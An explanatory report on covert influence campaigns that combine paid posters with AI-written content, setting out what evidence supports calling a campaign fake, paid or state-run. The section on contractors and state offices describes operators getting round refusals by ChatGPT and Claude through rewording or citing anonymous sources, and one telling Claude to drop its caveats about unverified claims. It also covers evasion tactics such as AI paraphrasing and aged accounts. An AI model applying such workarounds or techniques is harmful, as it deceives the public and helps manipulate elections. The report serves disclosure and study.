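# Covert influence campaigns that mix paid people with AI-generated content, and how far they can be attributed

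## What has to be shown before a campaign is called fake, paid or state-run

A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to shape public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. States, companies and political groups run such operations, mostly through social media accounts that look like those of ordinary citizens. Some pay real people to post, and many now use AI models to write, translate and illustrate the posts. Investigators at social media platforms, AI developers, newspapers, universities and specialist firms do not all see the same evidence. Platforms have login records, AI developers can look up what their own customers asked a model to write, and reporters usually have the public posts, some documents and sources willing to talk.

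Public posts can leave the main question open, as in a case Tiffany Hsu of The New York Times reported in April 2026. The Star published a fuller copy of her article as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026). The Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts sharing videos of AI-generated young men and women who praised Donald Trump in the months before the US midterm elections. Researchers at Purdue University found another dozen accounts on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and an analyst at Alethea, which tracks digital threats, found nine on YouTube. Some accounts had more than 35,000 followers. None of those the Times reviewed carried an AI label, and Trump had reposted a video from one of them.

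Many of the accounts were clearly connected. A blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court all said the same sentence, with the same ungrammatical caption. At least 13 profiles had the same garbled line in their bios, and several accounts followed one another. But the experts Hsu consulted could not tell whether the accounts came from a hired content farm (a business that mass-produces posts), a foreign influence operation, an experiment or something else. The Republican National Committee denied any involvement. TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and, according to The Star, found "zero indication of covert influence operations" and attributed them to spammers seeking engagement.

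TikTok (2024) defines a covert influence operation as a network of accounts that work together to mislead people or its systems and to influence public discussion of important social issues. It treats spam as a separate kind of deception. The accounts were deceptive and at least partly linked, so TikTok's verdict presumably depended on their purpose. TikTok's view deserves some weight because it holds device and login data that no outsider has, but its statement to the Times gave a conclusion but no evidence that anyone else could check.

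The clues that seemed to point abroad were weak. The avatar that Trump reposted had a heavy foreign accent in its first two videos and an American one the next day, but whoever makes a synthetic voice can choose its accent. Misspellings such as "presidont" would fit a foreign agency, cheap hired labour or one person working alone. KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1* interviews one such lone operator, a 22-year-old medical student in India who invented a pro-Trump nurse called Emily Hart to earn money from American men. He also tried a liberal woman with dyed red hair, but she failed to catch on. Hsu also found that neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted had come across similar left-leaning networks. A one-sided network may have a political sponsor, or its owner may just have found that content for that side earns more money.

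Cost does not narrow the list of possible operators either. The co-founder of Doublespeed, a company that sells synthetic influencers to advertisers, told the Times that each post probably cost $1 to $3 to generate. One account that the Times followed had posted 37 videos since early February. If all 304 accounts had kept that pace, their videos would have cost roughly $11,000 to $34,000, which a campaign contractor, a foreign agency or an ambitious spammer could afford.

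### Terms for the accounts and the people behind them

Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous opinion from ordinary people. Many covert influence operations rely on it, though an operation can also fake an institution. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators, very likely in Russia, who promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere.

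A sockpuppet is an account that appears to belong to an independent person but that someone else controls. In Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (November 2026), Tyler Johnston traced hundreds of them to an Israeli influence operation (Huang heads the chipmaker Nvidia). Fortune (2023) described bots as fake, automated accounts, but people also use the word for any account they distrust. "Bot" is more useful when it means an account that software operates. Such an account can be honest, as an automated weather feed is, and a person can run a sockpuppet by hand.

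A paid poster is a real person who posts assigned messages for money, from a personal account or a fake one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described firms that pay little-known creators small sums for large numbers of nearly identical political posts. One woman made dozens of videos for Steyer, a candidate in the California primary. Weeks later, she appeared on a different account complaining about the cost of living "here in Michigan".

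The operator is the person or organisation that runs the accounts and gets the content posted. A contractor is a company that runs a campaign for payment. The client is whoever commissions or pays for the campaign, and may be a state, a company or a political group. One organisation can fill more than one of these roles. If a ministry's own staff run the accounts, the ministry is the operator, and there may be no separate client.

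### Five claims that need separate evidence

A phrase like "paid Russian bots" takes two seconds to type and asserts a good deal. Anyone who wants to check it has to pull apart five claims:

- The accounts are coordinated.
- They misrepresent who they are.
- The text is AI-generated.
- A named operator runs them.
- A named client pays.

Any one of these can be true while the other four are false, as some invented cases make clear.

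Suppose a tenants' association emails its members a paragraph about a rent rise, and 200 of them post it that evening under their own names. The accounts are coordinated, meaning they act on a common plan. Nobody has lied about who they are, used AI or taken money, and a landlord who accuses a political party of running the accounts is wrong. Evidence of coordination consists of timing, text, links or behaviour that match more closely than a common interest or a news event alone would explain. Even very strong evidence of this kind does not show that a campaign is political. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group that investigates online campaigns, covers more than two dozen channels with duplicated videos and synchronised posting. DFRLab classed their output as low-quality material made to farm views.

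A retired accountant might pose online as a nurse because he wins more arguments about hospitals that way. Misrepresentation is the only accusation that is true of him, because he has one account, types every word himself and earns nothing, and the rumour that a nurses' union runs the account is false. To prove the misrepresentation, an investigator needs a fact about the holder that contradicts the profile, such as a stolen photograph or a login from the wrong country. What he writes about hospitals may be accurate. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, makes the same point about Meta's enforcement against networks, where the violation is the deceptive use of fake accounts, whatever the posts contain.

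A shopkeeper with poor written English might ask a chatbot to turn her notes on parking charges into posts, then publish them under her own name. The text is AI-generated, but she is a real person who is neither paid to post nor working for a state. Evidence that the text is AI-generated might be a detector's score, a chatbot message accidentally left in a post or, strongest of all, the AI developer's record of producing the text.

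Every account has an operator, so a claim about the operator is informative only if it names them. A local reporter might run two accounts under her own name, one for football and one for planning disputes, and write both by hand, unpaid. She operates both, even though they share no plan. In a real investigation, naming an operator requires evidence that the person controls the accounts: login data, a registration record, an internal document or an admission.

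Proof of a client means proof of money or instructions, such as a contract, an invoice, a bank transfer or a leaked brief. It does not show that the client runs the accounts. Suppose a brewery pays a comedian to praise its beer, and he writes the jokes himself and posts them on his own account, labelled as advertising. The brewery is the client, but neither it nor its agency runs the account. Court cases sometimes supply proof of a client. Michigan Public's *How Russian operatives covertly hired U.S. influencers to create viral videos* (2024) describes US charges against two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, whom prosecutors accused of funnelling nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that contracted with online influencers. An indictment is an accusation, but this one named the alleged payers and the sum. More often, the evidence does not reach the client. In November 2026,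 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had likely taken money and a marketing company that appeared to have organised the work, but not the client.

A case from September 2026 involves most of these claims. In *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) investigated YouTube channels whose hosts attacked Democratic politicians from what looked like their own kitchens. People close to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had privately wondered whether a foreign power was behind the channels. Researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, had at first suspected a political group. Seven accounts used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold" and ten channels reused one piece of music, which made coordination easy to establish. The hosts were actors using invented identities,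 and the scripts appeared to be at least partly written by a language model. One actor said the broker who hired him was Casgains, a brand belonging to a young entrepreneur, Caleb Chan. Tani also found a Casgains dashboard that tracked several of the channels under the label "anti-Dem".

That identified the operator, and Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026) reported that Chan later confirmed the details. YouTube removed 20 channels for breaking its spam rules. The campaign was "paid" in the sense that the actors worked for money, and one of Chan's companies had advertised $26 a video for similar work, but no outside sponsor has been established. Chan said that he had no paying clients and took no political sponsorship, and the investigation found no client. The actor who named Casgains called the videos "paid ads", but he also said he did not know who was paying him.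 One host had earlier fronted a channel attacking Trump, which lost momentum before he reappeared on a pro-Trump one. Chan denied any link to the pro-Trump channel. The switch looks more like a search for viewers than a political commission, though Chan has since presented himself as committed to a cause.

### What "state-run" adds

Calling a campaign state-run means claiming that a government operates it or is the client directing it. Praise for a government is far from enough to show this. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) lists 40 YouTube channels that supported the Bangladeshi government, but names nobody behind them. Another entry describes 147 channels as part of operations "linked to China". The two entries are different kinds of finding, and Google did not accuse Bangladesh of being behind the 40 channels.

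Location is better evidence of state involvement than political sympathy, but it does not prove that a state was involved. In TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, "operated from" refers to geography, and the company warns that it may be unable to attribute a network to any specific entity. The change log of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy records that Meta split its single rule against foreign or government interference into two, one for operators outside the country they target and one for operations attributable to a government actor. The Indian student behind Emily Hart, for example, was a foreigner addressing Americans about their politics, with no visible government involvement.

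Careful investigators attribute only what their evidence supports. OpenAI placed the users who promoted the sham institute in Russia. It also found traces of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators. The European Union's diplomatic service, in figures summarised by the Social Science Research Council, attributed 29% of the incidents it documented to Russia and 6% to China. It attributed the other 65% to neither country. Both countries work through opaque outside networks, which make links to a government harder to prove.

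### Hired commenters before and after AI

Fake, paid and state-run campaigns predate the use of language models. Russia used bots to meddle in the 2016 US election, and Columbia Journalism Review, drawing on the journalist Charlie Warzel, describes states as having moved from bots and paid trolls to hiring established influencers. The American marketing firm Rally Forge paid people to post in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

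OpenAI's first report on such operations, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), published in May, covers five campaigns: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one by a commercial company in Israel. All five used OpenAI's models alongside older methods. Accounts in the Chinese network, known as Spamouflage, posted AI-written comments on X in between posts apparently written by people struggling with a foreign language. A Russian campaign called Doppelganger mixed generated comments with memes that were sometimes years old. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, told Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* that the operators were "mixing the two". Showing that one post is AI-generated therefore doesn't show that the next one is, even on the same account.

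OpenAI saw little sign that the extra output had won real audiences. It rated none of the five campaigns above 2 on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. The Israeli case involved STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv whose fake accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), the announcement OpenAI published with the report, named STOIC as the source of the activity but did not name a client.

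## Campaigns that pay real people to post

Rally Forge ran its 2020 campaign from a shared online document. Teenagers around Phoenix, Arizona, some of them minors, took their posts from it and earned bonuses for posts that drew more reactions, two relatives of a participant told The Washington Post. The teenagers mostly replied to news stories, praising Donald Trump, attacking Joe Biden and casting doubt on postal voting and coronavirus case counts. Turning Point Action, an affiliate of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, financed the work and had paid Rally Forge $221,349 by early October that year.

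The team posted identical messages across three platforms. The Post identified more than 4,500 of the team's posts and believed there were many more. Facebook then banned the firm and removed 200 Facebook accounts, 55 pages and 76 Instagram accounts. Twitter suspended 262 accounts. Turning Point Action's field director, Austin Smith, called the work "sincere political activism conducted by real people".

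Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reply-Guys Go Hunting* (2020) examines 196 of the Facebook profiles and finds several in the real names of students from the Arizona area, along with many fakes, some with cartoon avatars and some with AI-generated faces. Some accounts posed as liberals, and others argued about elections before switching to promoting trophy hunting, the cause of another Rally Forge client. Smith's defence may hold for students who posted under their own names and believed what they wrote, but it cannot cover invented people or the duplicate accounts that participants ran under slight variations of their own names.

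### Inside the Moldovan network

A later network is much better documented because three reporters took the job undercover before Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Two worked for the Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă and one for the BBC. The network attacked President Maia Sandu and the governing pro-European party, PAS. The network grew out of the Victory Bloc, the political organisation of Ilan Shor, an oligarch who fled to Moscow and is under US and British sanctions.

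In 2024, Shor advertised publicly for help. DFRLab's *Malign interference in Moldova ahead of presidential election and European referendum* (2024) describes a Telegram chatbot that offered 500 lei (about $28) for registering and a further sum for each Facebook post, up to ten a month. For the 2025 campaign, the Bloc recruited by phone. Natalia Zaharescu of Ziarul de Gardă had already infiltrated Shor's organisation once under an alias. Her newspaper had published the story, but the alias was still on the contact list. According to Ziarul de Gardă's *Kremlin's Digital Army* (2025), the Bloc's office called a week later to offer her "free training on social networks".

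*How Russian-funded fake news network aims to disrupt election in Europe* (Marocico and Mirodan, 2025) describes the seminars that the BBC's reporter, "Ana", attended with 34 other recruits before anyone mentioned money. The recruits watched video tutorials during the day, joined a group call at about eight in the evening and sat regular tests. One seminar was titled "How to go from your kitchen to national leader". The supervisors, whom everyone called curators, spoke Russian. They taught the recruits to hide their phone numbers and post under false names, and one advised everybody to set up three accounts they wouldn't mind losing. For New Year, the recruits had to film themselves dancing to a set tune, with slogans about cheap gas and higher pensions on the screen, and the ten with the most views won iPhones.

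The best trainees moved up to a paid project called InfoLeader. A curator told its members that the organisers had phoned 12,000 activists and 10,000 sympathisers and ended up with just over 200 people.

Curators then sent assignments every few days, each with a topic, suggested text and a list of hashtags. They wanted participants to claim, among other things, that the government planned to falsify the election and that Sandu was involved in child trafficking. When a task attacking the capital's mayor annoyed some participants, a curator told them they were not "an enthusiasts' club" and that anyone who disliked the work should leave.

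Participants had to reword the text so that no two posts would be identical, and in February 2025 a curator recommended ChatGPT for this. The BBC's reporter also received ChatGPT training, with a warning that too much AI would stop posts from feeling "organic". But participants had to copy the hashtags exactly. According to DFRLab's *Paid to post*, curators used the hashtags to measure reach and had admitted to deliberately misspelling some of them. Posts with different wording therefore shared misspelt hashtags, until the curators reportedly switched to generic ones such as "Moldova".

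To get paid, participants sent a Telegram chatbot the link to each post, which checkers then approved or rejected. *Kremlin’s Digital Army (II)* describes the experience of Măriuța Nistor, another Ziarul de Gardă reporter. A curator told her that the monthly plan was 100 posts and that anyone who published more than 80 could earn 3,000 lei, about $170. Between 61 and 80 posts earned 2,800 lei, and the minimum was 600 lei for completing 30% to 40% of the plan. By the end of June, Nistor had submitted 29 links, and the checkers had accepted 26. She received 70 Tether, a cryptocurrency worth about a dollar a unit, and later another 60 for July. She had to publish the network's material to get this proof of payment, whereas the BBC's reporter posted only accurate statements.

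The curators paid per post, and some participants resubmitted posts from months before. Others shared recipes as their "personal" posts, which were meant to make a profile look like it was in everyday use. One curator said a recipe for Baba Neagră was interesting but would be rejected because it had no political angle. In August the payments were late. One participant wrote, "Honestly, I no longer feel like working," and the curators stopped giving out tasks for about ten days, until the payments were on their way. Someone watching only the public accounts might have noticed the pause but could only have guessed that late payments were the reason.

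### The evidence for Russian money

A curator who called himself Adam told InfoLeader members that the work was "paid directly from Moscow" through accounts at Promsvyazbank, a Russian state-owned bank that serves the defence ministry and holds shares in one of Shor's companies. The BBC filmed Alina Juc, who coordinated its reporter, asking someone on the phone to bring money from Moscow for her people's salaries. It also found photographs of Juc on the website of Evrazia, a Shor-linked organisation that the UK, US and EU have sanctioned for allegedly bribing Moldovan voters. A curator in Ziarul de Gardă's group said that InfoLeader and the Victory Bloc had the same accounting.

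No reporter traced a payment back to Russia. Nistor had no Promsvyazbank account, so she took cryptocurrency, and Ziarul de Gardă could not identify the sender. Zaharescu supplied details for a Promsvyazbank account, but the curators expelled her before payday. Adam also offered to send euros from Germany, France or the UK. The BBC could not establish who was meant to send the money Juc asked for.

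Russian funding through Shor's circle is the most likely explanation, because two newsrooms heard similar things from different people who thought they were talking to their own staff. Curators might exaggerate their backing to keep recruits loyal, but Juc was not addressing recruits when the BBC filmed her. There is less evidence that a particular Russian state body directed the campaign, since neither newsroom published an order or a transfer of money from one. The Russian embassy in London denied any interference. Shor and Evrazia did not reply to the BBC.

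The operator's identity is also uncertain. Adam described his team as independent specialists whom the Bloc had hired to train its activists, which would make them contractors. Two weeks before the vote, curators assigned some participants to promote a different party, Moldova Mare, and told them to delete everything about the Victory Bloc from their accounts. Moldova Mare's leader, Victoria Furtună, gained from this, but that alone doesn't show she asked for it. When Nistor called to ask about it, Furtună told her to stop promoting PAS.

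### Creators for hire in the United States

In 2026, American political groups began recruiting through the agencies and online platforms that advertisers already used to match small-time video makers with paid jobs. Bensinger and Thompson (2026), in *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, identified more than 100 creators whom a progressive group had paid up to $30 a post for videos about the cost of living. One of them, "Drew", presented himself as a young man near Dallas who was struggling with grocery bills. His video comparing living costs in Texas and California drew nearly 3 million views. He later admitted in a video that he had been paid for all of it and did not live in Texas.

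The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026) describes SideShift, one of the platforms that supply such creators. At least 87 people registered with it had posted for one of three Democratic campaigns, mostly without disclosing that they were paid. The woman who complained about prices "here in Michigan" was among them. She lived in Missouri and had earned more than $30,000 through SideShift from political and commercial jobs, including $1,320 from Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California.

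An agency called Activate HQ offered a Michigan TikTok user paid work on videos about rising costs. It told her by email that "disclosure is not required" and that her posts would not mention the sponsor, Majority Forward, a group linked to the Democrats' main Senate fundraising committee. The offer put her off. Majority Forward said the emails described the federal rules correctly.

Urban Legend, the influencer marketing company in Model Republic's investigation of posts about Nvidia, appears to pay by results. Under the terms in a 2023 copy of its web app, creators earn a fee for each "conversion", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. Counting conversions requires a link that identifies the creator. Each link takes the reader briefly through an intermediate address, mycreator.studio, which carries a code for the creator and the campaign, before opening the promoted article. Philip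 Dowdell, who wrote the investigation, searched for posts whose links took this route and found more than 8,000. Most were unrelated to AI, but they included posts from at least two dozen campaigns that were related to it.

These links serve the same purpose as the Moldovan chatbot, and they made the campaigns identifiable even when influencers worded their posts differently. They are good evidence that a post belonged to an Urban Legend campaign, because many of the destination addresses name the company as the source of the click. They do not show what any one influencer earned, which is one reason to keep Dowdell's wording that the influencers were "likely" paid. Urban Legend declined to comment.

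NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how willing influencers were to hide a payment. In October 2026, it emailed 60 US political influencers, posing as an invented consultancy called R&H Strategies. The emails offered $750 to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate who suited the influencer's politics, if the influencer did not disclose the payment (Tech Times UK, *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments*, 2026).

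| Response | Number |
|---|---|
| Interested, with no objection to the condition | 21 |
| Refused | 5 |
| Asked questions about the condition | 2 |
| Remainder, who presumably did not reply | 32 |

NewsGuard then held 12 phone interviews with interested influencers or their representatives, and nine confirmed they would post without disclosure. Three of the nine were talent managers, one of whom later disputed having accepted anything. NewsGuard stopped before any video was made or any money was paid.

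In NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), 21 of the 60 influencers expressed interest in such deals, which the headline reports as 35% who "agree". Nine (15%) confirmed on the phone, but even they had signed nothing. However, three-quarters of those who evidently replied did not object to hiding the payment. The sting is decent evidence that a campaign could hire undisclosed influencers without much trouble, but little evidence of how many have already taken such money.

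### One message in many wordings

Rally Forge's posts varied slightly in wording to get past automated filters, and the Moldovans used ChatGPT to rephrase theirs themselves. Software can now reword a message for every participant at once. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls this cyborg propaganda, in which many real people post AI-written variations of one central message from their own accounts.

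In one system that researchers have described, an organiser enters a single instruction, such as "oppose this tax bill". A language model combines it with information about each participant, including their background and writing style, to write a different caption for each person. The participants approve their captions and post them. The software then tracks the reactions, and the organiser can adjust the next instruction. Participants may take part for nothing, though a system can offer them money or game-like rewards.

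Organisers have long tried to direct large numbers of separate people. Kunst and colleagues point to Act.IL, an Israeli platform that mobilised civilians to amplify political messages until 2022, and to the "50 cent party", China's pro-government commenters, who paraphrased a common line. Paraphrasing by hand takes work, so organisers who wanted many posts usually had to give out templates, and identical posts are easy to find. Paraphrasing with a language model takes very little effort, so a search for repeated text may find nothing. Shared timing, links and targets can still connect the accounts.

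LogiVote is a commercial platform of this kind. It generates a unique comment for each user to post from their own account, and its sellers have marketed it to campaign professionals across the political spectrum. Kunst and colleagues report confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Their source is an investigation by White, apparently their co-author Rory White of Canada's National Observer, so the paper does not independently confirm the clients. They base their argument that such coordination is largely invisible on what the software can do and on earlier research. A count of how many LogiVote comments went undetected would be stronger evidence.

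The Moldovan network resembled cyborg propaganda in that real people used AI to vary a central message. However, many of its participants used false names, while participants in cyborg propaganda post under their real ones. Real names make it harder to say what is fake about a post.

### Sincere, paid and undisclosed

Kunst and colleagues describe two views of the people who take part. One is that the software turns citizens into someone else's mouthpieces. The other is that it lets ordinary people pool their influence, much as a union does, against elites who already know how to exploit the algorithms. The researchers locate the deception in hiding the central direction, which misleads the audience about how independent the apparent opinions are.

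Paid influencers have a similar defence. Josh Greene, a left-wing creator with nearly 800,000 followers, has taken money from at least seven politicians or groups supporting them, and did not always disclose it. He told reporters, in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that he accepts money only from candidates he would support anyway. Steyer's campaign paid him $21,500. Greene said he was critical of Steyer at first but came to see him as the most viable candidate. He may well have changed his mind on the merits, but viewers can't check, and those who don't know about the payment have no reason to ask whether it influenced him.

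In *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026) accept that payment and genuine belief often go together. They also warn that commenters now routinely accuse unpaid creators of taking money, and that closer scrutiny could lead platforms to remove innocent posts.

A company called Influenceable paid influencers to defend Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, during his impeachment. Tom Oliverson, a Republican state representative, complained of "manufactured outrage", but legal experts told The Texas Tribune (2023) that the company did not appear to have broken campaign finance or political advertising rules. Democratic donors ran a larger effort for Kamala Harris in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), it involved more than 500 creators, some of them known for comedy or cooking, and aimed to create the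 appearance of a groundswell.

The critics have the stronger argument. A sincere poster has not lied about an opinion, but viewers also learn something from the fact that the person chose to speak up, and from how many others did the same. A campaign that pays a hundred believers to post in one week raises that number without changing anyone's opinion, so viewers who don't know about the payments will overestimate how strongly people feel. Many viewers would want to know about the payments. In a July 2026 Rainey Center poll cited by Linzer and colleagues, three-quarters of respondents were concerned about creators posting about politics while taking money from a campaign, political committee or platform, and 48% opposed letting campaigns pay influencers to promote candidates even with disclosure.

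### What US rules require

No federal rule requires influencers to tell viewers that a politician or political group paid for a post. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, expects labels on paid posts about commercial products but exempts political messages. The Nightly's *The new dark money* reports that the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance, considered the matter and decided only that campaigns must disclose payments to a social media company for showing an influencer's post to more people. The influencer need not disclose payment for the post itself. Sean Cooksey, then the commission's Republican chair, argued that regulating influencers was impractical and that the First Amendment gives political speech more protection than commercial speech.

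Campaigns have to report their spending, so a payment may appear in public filings. If the money goes through an agency, the filings may show only the agency's fee, because federal campaigns need not list the subcontractors their vendors pay. In June 2026 Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a bill to require anyone paid by a candidate or political committee to say so clearly. He acknowledged that layers of vendors could still hide some payments.

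Four states, including California, require influencers to disclose paid political posts, but only for state and local races. Steyer's campaign first advertised for creators at $10 a video, then changed the offer to $1,000 a month and added a line telling creators to disclose, according to a news report on a California State Senate website. California's regulator investigated undisclosed posts by influencers the campaign had paid and closed the case without fines.

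Platform rules can discourage disclosure. TikTok bans paid political content in the United States, so a creator who labels a post as paid risks having it removed, and can evade the ban by not disclosing the payment. One influencer paid by Katie Porter, another candidate for governor of California, said that he and her campaign had agreed to put the disclosure in the comments so the video wouldn't be taken down. In seven cases involving Porter's influencers, the reporters found the disclosure only by opening a hidden section for comments that TikTok had flagged as potentially offensive.

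## Campaigns run by contractors and state offices with AI tools

In Moldova, the curators recommended ChatGPT only for rewording posts. Contractors and state offices that run the fake accounts themselves give AI much more of the work. The best evidence of how they divide the work between people and AI comes from AI developers' records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine such operations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could see some of these campaigns while the operators were still building them. Once a campaign went live, Anthropic had to rely on public posts and other companies' data.

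OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Trolling Stone", an operation whose staff defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. They also pestered the Argentine edition of Rolling Stone, which had published an article about him, and OpenAI named the operation after the magazine. Its users were very likely in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, among other places. The user in Pakistan, who had a connection to a for-hire business, wrote prompts in English, while the others mostly used Russian.

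The user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT for help carrying out instructions someone had sent. Each fake account had to post 20 times a day, and the sender wanted daily updates. A Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate another set of instructions into English, apparently for a colleague of the user in Pakistan. Russian speakers therefore seem to have managed a hired team there, though OpenAI named no client.

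The quota explains much of AI's appeal. Someone running ten accounts would need 200 posts a day. Typing them in Argentine Spanish, at two minutes each, would take more than six and a half hours.

### Planning

People usually decide whom a campaign attacks and what it claims. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. OpenAI linked the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user's plan already had six parts, including emailing complaints to Japanese politicians while posing as foreign residents and stirring up anger over US tariffs.

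ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead with other tools. The report included a hashtag, an unidiomatic Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", which OpenAI found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. The phrase is so unusual that finding it there is good evidence the campaign actually took place.

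Operators often respond to a refusal by changing the wording. When Claude refused to produce material for a smear in Malaysia, the operator negotiated a milder version and kept working. Another operator wanted Claude to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants so that the security forces would act against them. After Claude refused, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. These examples probably make refusals look less effective than they are, because an operator who gives up after one is less likely to appear in a threat report.

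The operator in the Central African Republic was a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, who produced daily material for Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had set up the station in 2017. The operator gave Claude a topic and talking points, and Claude produced scripts, briefings, graphics and social media posts. Anthropic concluded from the reused templates and standing instructions that most of the planning had happened offline. Some of the planning may have happened on another company's model, where Anthropic could not have seen it.

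Users working for three Iranian propaganda institutions had Claude write campaign plans, operating manuals and databases of targets. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office. The institutions still chose the aim, which was to promote an existing state doctrine.

Contractors also use AI to win business. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients, including running X and Telegram accounts. The user also asked it to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the pitches, so they may show only what Rybar hoped to sell.

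### Accounts and personas

In Malaysia, software took over most of the work of managing fake accounts. An operator used Claude to build a commercial platform for manipulating elections. Anthropic found clear links between the platform and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. In its documents, the operator called the platform a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

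The platform managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Each showed ordinary-looking activity for a period before its first political job, so an investigator could not have identified them just by looking for new or empty profiles. Dashboards recorded the likes and views the accounts generated for each politician, and users could set how many artificial views each should receive. The operator had also loaded census data and millions of voter records, covering all 222 parliamentary constituencies, to target voters on race, religion and royalty.

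The platform also had a news outlet called Malaysia Pulse. It took genuine Malaysian reporting, had Claude rewrite it several times and published the result under invented bylines. It also carried articles from Russian and Chinese state media with the source removed.

Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on the sitting prime minister's account. The request does not show that he or his office asked for the views, and Anthropic did not name a client. The operator tried to win a contract from Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it succeeded.

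Several African news sites published articles by a much simpler persona, "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI caught a user in Russia generating such articles and found no trace of Godsin in the university's library. His photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

Operators can buy accounts that someone else set up. One Facebook Page in the Godsin operation, Kenya Watchtower, was originally called Farmtown5. The operators had probably acquired it from a supplier with no part in the campaign.

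### Drafting and translation

AI saves the most labour in drafting and translation. The Trolling Stone users used ChatGPT to translate articles about Rudnev from Russian into Argentine Spanish, and then to generate reader comments to go underneath. On 26 October 2025, a Russian-speaking user edited an article that claimed to refute Rolling Stone. It appeared online the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, and comments attacking the magazine then cited it.

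OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes a Chinese operation whose users wrote prompts mainly in Chinese and produced comments in English, Chinese and Urdu. One account would post a comment and others would reply. For one TikTok video, ChatGPT had supplied the channel's name, the subtitles and every comment visible in OpenAI's screenshot. The users also generated dozens of complaints about a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party, and then a long article reporting a widespread backlash against the game.

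A single request can produce posts for several accounts. The Rybar user asked for a batch of seven tweets, and six of them appeared on six different X accounts. Someone looking only at X would have seen what looked like six people making related points in their own words. OpenAI could connect the accounts because it had the original batch. In another case, LKM Company, a French advertising agency that Anthropic identified as an operator, had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

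People still choose and correct what the AI writes. The user behind the Godsin articles passed on detailed edits in Russian and attributed them to a manager. Operators in both the Argentine and the African campaigns removed em-dashes, which many readers regard as a sign of AI writing, and this garbled one article in Ghana. More seriously, when Claude marked some claims as unverified, an operator working for Russian state media told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

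### Posting

AI developers know least about how a campaign's content gets posted. OpenAI, for example, could not establish how the Rybar user's tweets reached the accounts that published them. Those accounts might have belonged to colleagues or paid outsiders, or they might have been sockpuppets run by the Rybar user.

A campaign that automates posting may need very few people. One person in Bangladesh's Gaibandha District wrote a program that prompted Claude for 15 fake headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts at a time. A second program could upload finished videos to YouTube on a schedule set a month ahead. The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, but Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded the work.

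The Chinese police-linked user described a much larger workforce. The user's reports referred to "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party at home and abroad. According to one draft, the user's province had 300 operators, and other drafts mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The user claimed that the operations used thousands of accounts and that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download these Chinese open-weight models and run them on their own computers, so the developers have no record of that use.

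All these figures come from one user's drafts, and officials have reason to exaggerate when they report to their superiors. OpenAI could not confirm the staffing or the models. But it matched several of the operations to material online, including a fake obituary for a living dissident, so the user probably did not invent the whole programme.

Much of what the user described would be hard to leave to a language model, which may help explain why one province had 300 operators even though AI writes so much. Operators reportedly provoked a dissident into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. Others posed as US immigration officials to warn a critic. In one case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters and circulated the pictures as if strangers had made the posters.

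### Progress reports and staff management

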